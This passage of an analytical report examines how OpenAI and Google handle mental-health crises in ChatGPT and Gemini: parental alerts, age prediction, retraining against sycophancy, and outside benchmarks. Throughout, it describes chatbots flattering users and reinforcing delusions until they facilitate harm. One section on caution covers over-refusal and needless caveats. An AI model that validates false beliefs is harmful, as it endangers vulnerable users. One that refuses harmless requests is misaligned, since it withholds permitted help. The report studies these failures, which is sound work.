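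Parents can't read their teenager's ChatGPT conversations. The teenager can see which settings are on but can't change them while the accounts are linked. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

### How an alert reaches a parent

Automated systems look for messages that indicate a serious concern about self-harm. A small team of trained reviewers then checks for signs of acute distress. If the reviewers find such signs, OpenAI alerts the parent by email, text message or push notification. The alert briefly describes the type of concern and may include sources of support, but it contains nothing from the chat.

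The same team reviews possible signs of disordered eating, though only in ordinary chats and not in ChatGPT's tools for work and coding.

ChatGPT warns adults before their Trusted Contact is alerted, but OpenAI's help pages don't mention a similar warning for teenagers before an alert goes to a parent. There is a case for not warning them, because a frightened teenager could use the time to unlink their account from the parent's, which stops the alerts.

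The pages don't say how quickly the reviewers aim to work either. OpenAI tells parents that the notifications are not real-time monitoring and may not start until a few hours after the accounts are linked. A parent who links the accounts during an emergency may therefore not receive notifications that night.

HLTH reported that OpenAI told parents in 2025 it would rather alert them unnecessarily than miss a real emergency. That is a reasonable choice for children, but the October 2026 report of missed alerts suggests that the system still overlooks some emergencies.

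### Age prediction

Teenagers can give a false date of birth, so OpenAI uses age prediction as an extra check. Its signals include how long the account has existed, the user's stated age, the times of day they are active, their usage over time and the general topics they discuss. The prediction can be wrong, since an account that is busy after school and full of algebra homework could belong to a teenager or a math tutor.

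Users the system moves to ChatGPT for Teens keep access but get stronger filters for graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual or romantic role-play, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. They also have limits on some features and see no ads. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would apply the teen settings whenever it couldn't confirm a user's age.

An adult whom the system has mistaken for a minor can confirm their age through Persona, an outside verification company. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives the person's date of birth or an age estimate, but not the selfie or the ID. It then stops predicting that person's age.

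OpenAI says age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rates on that page. At ChatGPT's size, errors could affect many people. Suppose that 100 million of a billion weekly users are under 18 and the system misjudges 5% of each group. It would then treat 5 million minors as adults and 45 million adults as minors, and about a third of the people in the teen version would be adults. These numbers are invented, but they show why OpenAI should publish separate error rates for minors and adults rather than a single accuracy figure.

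The 45 million adults would have a reason to complain and a way to fix the mistake, but the 5 million minors would have little reason to report having too much freedom, and their parents might never find out.

If ChatGPT classifies a linked teenager as 18 or older, it breaks the link, which removes the parental controls and stops the alerts. OpenAI notifies the parent, but a parent who knows that the child is 15 can't correct the error. Only the teenager can verify their age, and OpenAI advises the parent to talk with them about doing so (*What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*). A teenager who is hiding a crisis has a reason to refuse. OpenAI could keep the link in place until the teenager passes an age check.

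### Teenagers whose parents never link an account

Age prediction gives a teenager safer replies but doesn't give OpenAI anyone to contact. A 15-year-old without a linked parent gets the teen filters, the trained replies and the helplines, but nobody at home will receive a safety notification if the teenager describes a suicide plan. Only adults can use Trusted Contact, so the teenager can't nominate an aunt or a coach either.

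Parents may not link an account because they don't know about the controls, don't use ChatGPT themselves or don't realize that their child does. Emma's parents didn't know she had access to Gemini. If Google had used a version of OpenAI's system that waited for a parent to enroll, it would probably have missed her.

Linking accounts also requires the teenager's cooperation. A teenager who feels watched can refuse the invitation, unlink later or open a second account. Families in which parents and children already talk about what happens online are the most likely to link accounts, but they may need the alerts least.

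OpenAI's help pages describe no check that the person linked to a teenager's account is a parent or guardian. A teenager could therefore link to an older friend, which would prevent a parent from linking because each account allows only one link. A teenager with a dangerous parent could also link to a safer adult, but OpenAI doesn't offer linking for that purpose.

### Restricting replies or alerting an adult

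Restricting what the chatbot says can prevent harm long before a crisis without intruding on the child's privacy. If Gemini had told Emma that it couldn't diagnose her and suggested that she talk to her mother, her situation might never have become serious enough to need an alert. But the restriction has to hold over thousands of messages, and no one outside the conversation knows when it fails.

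An alert can still help after a chatbot has responded badly, and it brings in someone who can sit with the child, call a doctor and make the home safer. In Emma's case, an alert worked where everything else had allegedly failed, but partly by luck, because it depended on a former employee who still read messages from her old school. Parents may also miss OpenAI's alerts if they have changed phone numbers or never open the email account they used to sign up.

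A teenager may be suicidal because her father hits her or because her family would throw her out if they knew she was gay. OpenAI's alert to parents would not reveal what she wrote, but a violent or controlling parent could demand to know what prompted it. She can unlink the accounts in advance, but OpenAI notifies the parent of that too.

A correct alert about a minor can do harm if it goes to an unsafe parent. The earlier rule for when an alert is worthwhile assumed that correct alerts always do good, so it needs another term for minors. Let q be the share of correct alerts that go to unsafe parents, B the benefit of an alert to a safe parent, and H the harm of an alert to an unsafe one. Correct alerts help on average only if (1 − q)B is greater than qH. If H is three times as large as B, they help as long as fewer than a quarter go to unsafe parents.

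The true share is unknown, but it is probably well below a quarter, so alerting parents by default seems right to me. An alert could still harm a child whose parent is abusive, though, and reviewers can see details in the conversation that the formula doesn't include, such as a teenager writing that he is afraid of his father. OpenAI's help pages don't say whether reviewers can withhold an alert in such a case or contact someone else. They should be able to do both, which would require a second adult on file, such as a grandparent or a school counselor.

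Google could offer this more easily for school accounts, because schools already have staff whose job is to respond to a student in danger. It could send serious cases to a counselor, who would decide whether calling home was safe. Students would lose some privacy, and a school with one counselor for hundreds of children might not be able to handle many false alarms. The school would also have to remove staff from the contact list when they left.

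This table shows how the options differ for a teenager today.

| Where the teenager is chatting | Can an adult switch it off? | Does the company alert an adult? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini app, personal account | Yes, with Family Link | No |
| Gemini app, school account | Yes, the school's administrators can | No alert described |
| AI Mode | Only by blocking Search | No alert described |
| ChatGPT, linked to a parent | At set times, with quiet hours | Yes, after human review |
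| ChatGPT, not linked | Not with parental controls | No |

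## Do the measures stop chatbots reinforcing vulnerable users?

Hotline panels and alerts to parents depend on the user showing signs of danger, and a person with a growing false belief may not show any. That person's safety depends mostly on the chatbot's replies. Google and OpenAI have both trained their models to respond better in these conversations, but Google's April announcement includes no results. OpenAI's results show a large improvement in its model's replies, but they don't show whether users fare better.

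### How a belief grows over a conversation

Suppose a man who lives alone comes to believe that his neighbor's new antenna is there to spy on him. A chatbot can strengthen the belief without ever writing "you're right":

1. The man states the belief as a fact and asks what the antenna could be picking up from his bedroom.
2. The chatbot answers the question as he put it, with a list of what antennas can receive. It has now accepted his premise.
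3. That answer becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next reply. Both sides of the conversation now treat the spying as real, so another reply that does the same is the natural continuation.
4. The man returns with something new, such as a van he saw that morning, and the chatbot suggests how the van and the antenna might be connected.

The last step does more damage than simple agreement because the chatbot has given the man a theory about the van that he might not have thought of himself.

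A chatbot's agreement also misleads the user about how much evidence he has. Suppose he is 10% sure of a claim at first, which is odds of 1 to 9. He takes the chatbot for an independent judge that is twice as likely to agree with a true claim as with a false one, so each agreement doubles his odds. After five agreements they are 32 to 9, and he is 78% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, its agreement is not evidence, and he should still be only 10% sure. People don't do this arithmetic in their heads, but the example shows that someone can reason sensibly and still end up badly wrong because he can't distinguish sycophantic agreement from informed agreement.

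Memory and role-play can keep a chatbot reinforcing a user's false beliefs. A new chat normally starts without the earlier text, so the model can respond afresh. But if a memory feature has saved that a user's neighbor is spying on him, the new chat starts with that belief. In role-play, the model is supposed to stay inside the story, so contradicting the user looks like a mistake. This becomes dangerous when the user stops treating the story as fiction, a change that may not show in the conversation. In the Gavalas case, Google and the family disagree about whether the conversation was role-play.

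A crisis panel may never appear in a conversation like this. Gemini's one-touch interface responds to a potential suicide or self-harm crisis, but the man with the antenna wants to live, and someone in a manic episode may even feel wonderful. The broader "Help is available" module could appear if Gemini recognized a mental health problem, but the man is writing about radio equipment and a neighbor. Even if he saw the module, he would have little reason to use it, because he thinks he needs a lawyer or an electrician.

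### What the companies trained their models to do

Jones Bell and Richardson write that Google trained Gemini "not to agree with or reinforce false beliefs" and to separate a person's experience from objective fact. In the antenna example, Gemini might acknowledge that feeling watched is frightening, then explain that most antennas on houses receive television. The man's fear is real whether or not the neighbor is spying, so Gemini can take it seriously without agreeing with his belief.

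Gemini often can't verify whether a user's belief is false. Some people really are being spied on by a neighbor, and a chatbot that corrected them would harm them in a different way. OpenAI's rule avoids part of this problem by barring the model from affirming "ungrounded beliefs" that may relate to mental or emotional distress. The model can check whether the user has offered any grounds for a belief without establishing whether the belief is true.

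OpenAI wrote standards for three areas: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. The psychosis and mania standards also cover milder signs, such as a single delusion in someone who otherwise seems well. OpenAI asked outside clinicians to check its definitions, and some of the clinicians wrote ideal replies to difficult messages. The company then trained the model to meet the standards and evaluated its replies before and after training.

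In OpenAI's example for delusions, a user writes that a vessel hovered over their house, that aircraft are targeting them, and that someone is stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges that the user is scared, then states flatly that no outside force can steal or insert thoughts. It is less definite about what the user saw in the sky, which is sensible because only the first point is certain. It suggests a calming exercise and a conversation with a professional, a friend or a doctor. It also mentions 988, although the user has not written about suicide, so a trained reply can offer a hotline in cases that would not trigger a suicide panel.

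The example has flaws. ChatGPT tells the user that feeling targeted means "You're paying very close attention," which a person who feels persecuted could take as praise for staying alert. It also ends with "Let's keep talking" and another question. This may steady a frightened person, but it may also keep them in the chat when they could be phoning the friend. OpenAI chose this reply to show the training at its best, so its flaws suggest that a good standard is hard to write.

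### The October 2025 results

OpenAI tested its default model before and after the retraining on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. The compliance score is the share of replies that met OpenAI's written standard. Clinicians separately compared the new model with GPT-4o, the older model involved in the Raine case.

| Area | Compliance score, August to October | Failures per 100 replies | Clinicians: fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o |
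| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% to 92% | 73 to 8 | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 23 to 9 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 50 to 3 | 42% |

On the conversations in the first row, failures fell 89%, from 73 in 100 with the August model to 8 in 100. The August model was the default for hundreds of millions of people.

The clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated tests did. A 39% reduction means that for every 100 undesired replies from GPT-4o, the new model would still give about 61. The clinicians saw the most improvement on suicide and self-harm, where the automated tests showed the least.

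The different starting points may explain some of this. The automated tests compared the new model with the August version of GPT-5, and the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. If GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o at handling delusions, some of the jump from 27% to 92% only brought performance back to GPT-4o's level. OpenAI's post gives no compliance score for GPT-4o, so outsiders can't check.

The clinicians also disagreed with one another. Any two of them reached the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time, and some of that agreement would occur by chance. Researchers often correct for chance with a statistic called kappa:

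κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If each clinician marked half of the replies as undesired, chance agreement would be 50%, and observed agreement of 74% would give a kappa of 0.48. If each marked a fifth as undesired, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be 0.19. OpenAI described the reliability as "fair" but didn't publish the share of replies that clinicians marked as undesired.

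Experts disagree about roughly one reply in four. Random differences in judgment tend to make two models look more alike than they are, so the true improvement over GPT-4o may be larger than the clinicians' figures suggest. A compliance score of 92% means that 92% of the replies met the standard OpenAI settled on. It can't be read as the share clinicians would approve of, because they disagree too often.

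### What a company's own test can and can't show

According to OpenAI's October 2025 addendum, language models graded the automated tests against the company's policy. OpenAI had also trained the chatbot toward its own standards, so a high score shows that the chatbot learned what OpenAI wanted to teach. If the standards overlook a problem, the training and the grading will probably both miss it. For example, a standard might forbid the chatbot to agree with a user that his neighbor is spying on him, but not mention helping him keep a daily log of the neighbor's movements. A chatbot could then pass every test while helping him collect what he sees as evidence of spying.

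Choosing hard cases makes the tests more informative than a set of easy questions, but it also tends to exaggerate improvement. OpenAI built the tests around conversations in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". Two equally good models might each give a bad reply to a random 10% of conversations. If a company tests both on 1,000 conversations in which the first model failed, the first scores 0% and the second about 90%.

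This may explain some of the jump from 27% to 92%, but probably not most of it. In a later card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, scored 46.6% on the mental health test, compared with 94.4% for the retrained default model, so a different model didn't automatically do well. OpenAI also estimated that the retraining cut failures in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in actual use. That is probably the best single figure for the improvement because it comes from real conversations, though OpenAI still decided what counted as a failure.

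In September 2025, OpenAI decided to send conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models. If the router used GPT-5 Thinking, the decision helped at the time, because the August default model scored lower on the same test, at only 25.1%. Within weeks, however, the retrained default model handled these conversations much better than GPT-5 Thinking did.

Stamatis and Hull (2026) argue more broadly that safety tests for mental health mostly use small sets of simulated conversations, and that nobody knows how closely these resemble what people actually write. Both work for Slingshot AI, which has built a chatbot for mental health support, so they have a commercial interest in finding fault with tests of general-purpose models. Their criticism applies only partly to OpenAI, whose test sets are fairly large and draw on real conversations, though only the hardest ones.

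### Have newer models kept the gains?

The measures have not improved steadily. GPT-5.1 Instant, the next default model, scored 88.3% on the mental health test, down from 94.4%, and 94.5% on emotional reliance, down from 98.6%, so it failed about twice as often on the first and four times as often on the second. It still did far better than the August 2025 model, but a company can lose part of a safety gain when it replaces a model for other reasons.

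The same card lists a score of 68.8% for emotional reliance for the August 2025 model, which OpenAI had earlier scored at 50.7%. The result rose by 18 points even though the model had not changed. That is a good reason not to compare scores from different cards, and OpenAI warns against doing so.

By 2026, OpenAI was also using simulated users who adapt to the chatbot's replies. A fixed conversation can't show whether a slightly too agreeable answer leads to a worse one, but a simulated user can take up the answer and push further. This is much closer to the way reinforcement builds up. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, gives these shares of replies that broke no safety policy:

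| Area | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

All three scores fell, but only the drop for self-harm was statistically significant. The share of bad replies about self-harm tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. Testing with real users is more relevant, but dangerous conversations are so rare that a short experiment could easily miss a change.

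These percentages count individual replies, so they can hide repeated failures within a single conversation, which are what matter here. In 50 conversations with 20 replies each, a score of 98.1% would mean that 19 of the 1,000 replies were bad. The score would be the same whether 19 conversations had one bad reply each, which most of those users might never notice, or the chatbot agreed with a delusion 19 times in one conversation. Bad replies are likely to cluster because each reply influences the next. OpenAI could show how much they cluster by also publishing the share of conversations with several bad replies in a row.

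In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra, its most capable model at the time, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed no significant change from their predecessors, so how well the safeguard works may depend on which model a user gets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, added the company's MentalHealthBench tests to the simulated conversations, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. The August figures are recent but no longer cover OpenAI's newest models.

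Google has not linked its claim about false beliefs to any such record. Its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, which has results from May 2026, refers readers to the earlier Gemini 3 Flash card for the company's approach to safety evaluation and for known limitations.

### Do the safeguards come too late?

Critics object that a hotline button comes at the end of a process that the chatbot helped to start. By the time a user writes about suicide, he may have spent weeks learning to trust the chatbot over his family. The Gavalas family describes this pattern, and by Google's own account the hotline referrals did not prevent the death.

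Crisis panels can still help when they appear late. Many suicidal people who reach a crisis line feel better by the end of the call. Some users are also already in crisis when they first open the chatbot, and removing the panels would leave them worse off. The delay is a reason to add earlier measures, which both companies say they have done.

The retraining largely addresses this criticism for ChatGPT. If a chatbot questions the premise about the antenna in its first reply, it interrupts the process before there is anything to escalate, and OpenAI has evidence that its model does this more often than it used to. The retraining is a weaker answer for role-play, because Transluce found that newer models still sometimes struggle with that and with creative writing about suicide. The same answer is plausible for Gemini, but the only support for it is Google's own account.

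### Are agreeableness and engagement still part of the design?

Jennifer King, a privacy and data policy fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, calls the guardrails obviously necessary. But she told KQED that the agreeableness built into chatbots encourages unstable behavior. If she is right, companies that keep their chatbots agreeable undermine their own safeguards. Lawyers for the Gavalas and Raine families similarly allege that Google and OpenAI designed their chatbots to keep people engaged.

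Commercial incentives are also a concern, because users who become attached to a chatbot are more likely to come back and perhaps to pay. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* describes a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 that listed "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competition. The outlet sees a dilemma for the company, because the humanlike warmth that attracts many users can also make the chatbot risky for people in crisis.

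OpenAI can reply that its retraining went against this incentive. The company taught ChatGPT to send people back to their friends and families, and estimated that replies that fell short of its standard on emotional reliance became about 80% less frequent in actual use. By September 2026 it said its models should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. A company interested only in how much time people spend on ChatGPT would not have chosen these goals. The leaked paper also predates the retraining, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's thinking in early 2025 than of how ChatGPT behaves now.

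Warmth can be useful because a person who is ashamed of their thoughts may tell a friendly chatbot but not a cold one, and the chatbot can't suggest help for a problem the user hasn't mentioned. It becomes a problem when the chatbot goes beyond sympathy, such as "that sounds frightening", and endorses the user's claims, such as by saying "you're right to be suspicious".

The retraining addresses only part of King's criticism. OpenAI's standards cover conversations with signs of distress, delusion or unhealthy attachment, but ChatGPT tends to agree with users in other conversations too. If it readily agrees that a user's boss is unfair and his sister is selfish, he may trust it by the time he mentions the antenna. In August 2025, OpenAI listed sycophancy, emotional reliance and mental health emergencies as separate areas it was working to improve. The October standards covered the last two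 but not sycophancy in ordinary conversations.

The compliance scores also don't show what OpenAI would do if safety and engagement conflicted. OpenAI could answer the criticism about engagement by publishing how the October update changed the time people spent with ChatGPT, particularly the heaviest users. If their use fell and the company kept the update, critics would have to concede that it had accepted lower engagement for the sake of safety. Google could do the same for Gemini. Its April announcement lists protections against emotional dependence only for minors, so Google has hardly answered the criticism where adults are concerned.

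### Did the companies consult outside experts?

King also said that many people study these problems but are "often not consulted". That is hard to say of OpenAI since late 2025. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors from a network of nearly 300 clinicians, who have practiced in 60 countries, contributed to the October retraining. OpenAI also has a Council on Well-Being and AI, and more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop MentalHealthBench.

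Her point about timing is stronger. She said the companies could have anticipated some of these harms, since people have long behaved badly with technology. OpenAI's own record supports her, because it launched the August 2025 model before it had tests for delusions and emotional reliance. When it later ran those tests, the model failed 73% of the hard cases on delusions. If clinicians had helped to write such a test a few months earlier, OpenAI would have known about the weakness before release.

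The clinicians OpenAI consulted wrote sample replies, rated answers and advised on the approach, but OpenAI doesn't say that they could delay a model. That power would have mattered in August 2026, when the self-harm score fell and the company decided to go ahead.

Google is more open to this criticism. Its announcement says clinical experts helped develop the "Help is available" module, and one of the announcement's two authors is Google's clinical director. For the training against false beliefs, it mentions only the company's own clinical, engineering and safety teams. Google may have consulted outsiders, but if so, it hasn't said who they were or what they advised.

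### Is there clinical proof?

Guadalupe Hayes-Mota demanded proof of clinically validated guidelines for crisis detection, and that demand applies equally to the chatbots' replies. Clinicians can agree that a reply looks right and still be wrong about its effect. A calm correction might weaken the man's belief about the antenna, or it might convince him that the chatbot is conspiring with the neighbor. The only way to find out is to track what happens to people afterward.

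Hardly anyone has tested whether the measures stop chatbots reinforcing vulnerable users. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review in *npj Digital Medicine* by Alexander Diel, John Torous, Pim Cuijpers and others. They screened 3,137 papers, kept 119 on the mental health harms of chatbots like Gemini and ChatGPT, and cataloged 22 types of harm. They concluded that it remains unclear how often sycophancy occurs and how it affects users.

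Psychiatrists' experience suggests a real problem but doesn't show how large it is. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, has seen a sharp rise in cases in which chatbots appear to have reinforced false beliefs, according to The Decoder. He wants more research and clear guidelines. Chatbots making people worse could explain the rise, but so could more people with psychosis using chatbots, or doctors learning to ask about chatbot use. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania doesn't show whether chatbots are making people worse either, because many of those users would have been ill without ChatGPT.

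Uncertainty about how much harm sycophancy does limits the case against the companies, but it also means nobody knows how much harm their retraining has prevented. Still, the companies are the ones releasing the product, and they have the data. OpenAI already tries new models on some users before a full release and checks for bad replies. With users' consent, it could also ask people with and without the new model a few weeks later how they were sleeping, whether they had seen friends, and how firmly they held a belief they had discussed with the chatbot. It could do this without giving anyone a chatbot it thought was unsafe. Hayes-Mota's criticism applies to both companies until one of them does something like this.

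### Can a chatbot be too careful?

Heavy caution may also drive away people whom the chatbot was helping. A widow who wants to talk about her husband at two in the morning may not need a hotline, and she may stop writing if the chatbot refers her to one every time she mentions being sad. In the trial on the support app Koko, one of the most common reasons people gave for not using a crisis service was that they just wanted to chat. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can be a supportive space for people to work through their feelings.

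Most of the scores above would not reveal this problem. They count replies that break a safety policy, and a chatbot that answered every message with "I can't discuss that" would produce very few. GPT-6 Luna became better at resisting attempts to get around its rules, but OpenAI noted that some of the gain might come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

OpenAI has begun to measure whether its models are too cautious. When it announced MentalHealthBench, it wrote that most earlier evaluations had focused on emergencies, and that ordinary conversations about stress or a difficult relationship call for practical judgment and respect for people's agency. It also reports that its GPT-6 models handle harmful requests more safely than earlier ones, while being less likely to refuse harmless requests or add needless and judgmental caveats. If so, caution doesn't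 have to reduce usefulness as much as feared.

The worry that users will leave is a good reason to avoid blunt refusals and automatic hotline numbers, but a weak reason to agree with delusions. The man with the antenna might well leave a chatbot that called him paranoid, but he has less reason to leave one that takes his fear seriously, explains what the antenna probably does, and asks whether a friend could come over and look at it with him. Some users will still prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, and a careful company may lose them to a less careful competitor. Neither Google nor OpenAI has published how many people stop using its chatbot after a reply like this, or whether those who leave turn to a person or to another chatbot.

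## What do outside tests of Gemini and ChatGPT show?

Outside researchers have tested Google's and OpenAI's models with the same conversations and graded the replies by the same rules. Their results suggest that newer models reinforce delusions much less than those from 2024 and 2025, and that models recognize a crisis more reliably than they direct someone to the right help. The results don't show which company's product is safer. Most researchers test the model through an API, which lets software developers use it without the company's app, so Gemini's panels and ChatGPT's notifications don't affect most of the scores.

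### Replies to suicide-related questions

RAND, a research organization, published an early comparison in 2025. McBain and colleagues wrote 30 questions related to suicide, ranging from statistics to requests for therapeutic guidance. They asked 13 clinicians to rate each question's risk on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *ai chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide related questions study finds*. They then asked ChatGPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each question 100 times, collecting 9,000 replies in total.

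*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of studies on that question, reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all declined to answer very-high-risk questions in a RAND study. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, but Gemini did not. Across the studies reviewed, chatbots matched clinical judgment fairly well when risk was very low or very high, but failed at the levels in between. This is a serious weakness because a person who asks for advice on coping with dark thoughts may well be at intermediate risk. The models RAND tested are now obsolete, and the study mainly measured whether a model answered, not whether the answer would have helped.

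Newer tests grade the content of the reply. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 bare models for the company Scale AI. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations. The user sends one message in 299 of them and three in nearly all the rest. Three AI models graded the replies. On a sample of 75 conversations, the AI graders agreed with clinicians (a kappa of 0.73) more closely than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.64).

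Each conversation has its own list of criteria, which clinicians weighted from 1 to 20 by importance:

score = weights of the criteria the reply meets / weights of all the criteria

Suppose the clinicians gave 20 points for asking whether the user is safe, 15 for naming a crisis line and 5 for acknowledging the user's pain. A reply that asked about safety and acknowledged the pain would score 25 out of 40, or 62.5%, without naming a crisis line.

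The median model scored 71.4%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 led with 88.4%, and neither Google nor OpenAI had a model in the top three. The exact order means little, because only 11 of the 24 gaps between neighboring models were statistically clear.

The models were better at avoiding harm than at giving help. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for harmless replies, 70.3% for practical resources and 46.0% for de-escalation. Replies scored about the same as the danger grew, averaging about 70% when the user was planning self-harm and 72% when the user was acting on it.

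In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it missed at least one step that clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular service. In a sample of 200 of these conversations, the model still offered some route to human help in 94.5%. If that sample is representative, the model would have offered no such route in about 2% of all the conversations where it fully recognized the crisis.

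The same sample provides some support for Google's choice of a panel that stays on the screen. In 21% of the cases with several messages, the model had offered a way to get help earlier but left it out of its last reply. A hotline option that stayed visible would have made up for the omission.

### Reinforcement of delusions

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real chat histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, related to their chatbot use. The researchers replayed 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages each. A bare model wrote one reply to each user message, and GPT-5.1 graded the reply for 16 behaviors linked to delusional spirals.

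The test shows whether a model will change course after another chatbot has been agreeing with the user. It doesn't show how a model's own mistakes build up, because the next message always came from the original chat.

| Model | Replies with delusional behavior | Replies that facilitated harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | Under 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.0% | 5.6% |
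| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |

The rate of delusional behavior in the original chats was 86.2%, but the researchers had picked excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its rate was only 50.3%. The drop from 50.3% to 15.6% is therefore a better measure of OpenAI's progress than the drop from 86.2%.

The table seems to favor OpenAI, but Moore and colleagues advise against comparing model families, because the companies released their models at different times. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model in the Gavalas case, is older than GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result makes it more plausible that the model reinforced Jonathan Gavalas's delusion, as his family says, but it can't show what happened in his conversations.

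As a grader, GPT-5.1 matched human judgments 77.9% of the time, and it might be biased toward other OpenAI models. That bias couldn't easily explain the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, since OpenAI made both.

Longer histories made the results worse. With 350 earlier messages added, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This is evidence that the problem with long chats OpenAI admitted in August 2025 remains.

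Transluce published a larger test on August 31, 2026. It covered 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026, and used 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The conversations averaged about 20 messages. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviors that automated judges looked for.

GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of Transluce's simulated conversations. The newest models did so less often, though their rates still varied widely, from about 2% to 36%. This supports OpenAI's claim of large gains with evidence the company didn't grade itself.

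OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymized patterns from real chats to make its simulated users more realistic, so the simulated users may resemble real ChatGPT users more closely than real Gemini users.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) sent the same 30 messages, each standing for one day, to 15 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The user in these messages grows more suspicious on schedule, whatever the model replies. This makes the comparison fairer than tests with simulated users who respond to the chatbot, where no two models face quite the same conversation. But it also means that a good reply on day 5 can't make the user calmer on day 6.

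### Ratings and tests for young users

Common Sense Media, the advocacy group that tested Google's AI Mode, rates whole products for families. Its overall ratings of the two companies' products look like this:

| Date | What it rated | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | Gemini's versions for under-13s and teenagers | High |
| November 2025 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI as mental health support for teenagers | Unacceptable |
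| July 2026 | AI answers in Google Search | Unacceptable |
| October 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Unacceptable |

Common Sense Media objected in *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) that Gemini's versions for kids and teens both seemed to be the adult version with extra safety features.

The November assessment is the only one in the table that covers both chatbots. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) rates the products for that use alone, which explains why Gemini could be a "high" risk in September and an "unacceptable" one two months later. *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Klein, 2025) reports that the group worked with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab and spent four months on the tests, which included ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Common Sense Media (2025) acknowledged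 that the chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm. Its main complaint was that they kept missing other mental health conditions, which affect about a fifth of young people.

The October 2026 rating came less than two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that testers found it failed in five key areas. The rating is harsh, even though ChatGPT for Teens has more protections than the product Common Sense Media had earlier credited with "meaningful progress". But it doesn't show that Gemini is safer for teenagers, because Gemini's milder rating is more than a year old and predates the April safeguards.

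These ratings can help a parent decide whether to allow a chatbot, but they are less useful for comparing crisis safeguards because each label combines many risks. For example, Common Sense Media explains that the rating for Google Search also reflects that it does children's homework for them and confidently gives wrong answers.

KORA is a public benchmark that scores AI models on child safety. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports that the average model failed in nearly half of the scenarios, which covered 25 kinds of risk. The complaint in Emma v. Google cites KORA's results for Gemini 3 Flash. The results are relevant to the family's claim that Google could have foreseen problems, but they may not reflect how AI Mode, which the girl used, behaves, because it adds Google's own software and instructions to a model.

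KORA has since tested 11 consumer apps, including Gemini. One AI model plays the child, and another judges the conversation. KORA tests each app without adding protections and sets up a child's profile only if sign-up requires one. This fairly represents what a child would encounter on an adult's phone, but it may leave out the limits on companionship that Google applies to users it knows are minors.

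Each app's results come from 104 conversations, four for each of 26 risks. That is enough for a rough overall score, with a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, but four conversations give little information about a single risk. An app that mishandled 30% of conversations about self-harm would still have a 24% chance of handling all four correctly.

A related benchmark from apgard could help separate the effects of the model from those of the protections around it. Apgard used KORA's tool to run 1,380 scenarios about young people's mental well-being on 18 models, both in their default state and with prompts that took account of the user being a child. If a model does much better with those prompts, a company's ability to recognize minors matters much more.

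### Why the rankings conflict

The four largest recent tests differ in almost every part of their design:

| Test | What the researchers tested | Conversations | Graders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rein and colleagues | 25 bare models | Mostly one or three user messages | Three AI models |
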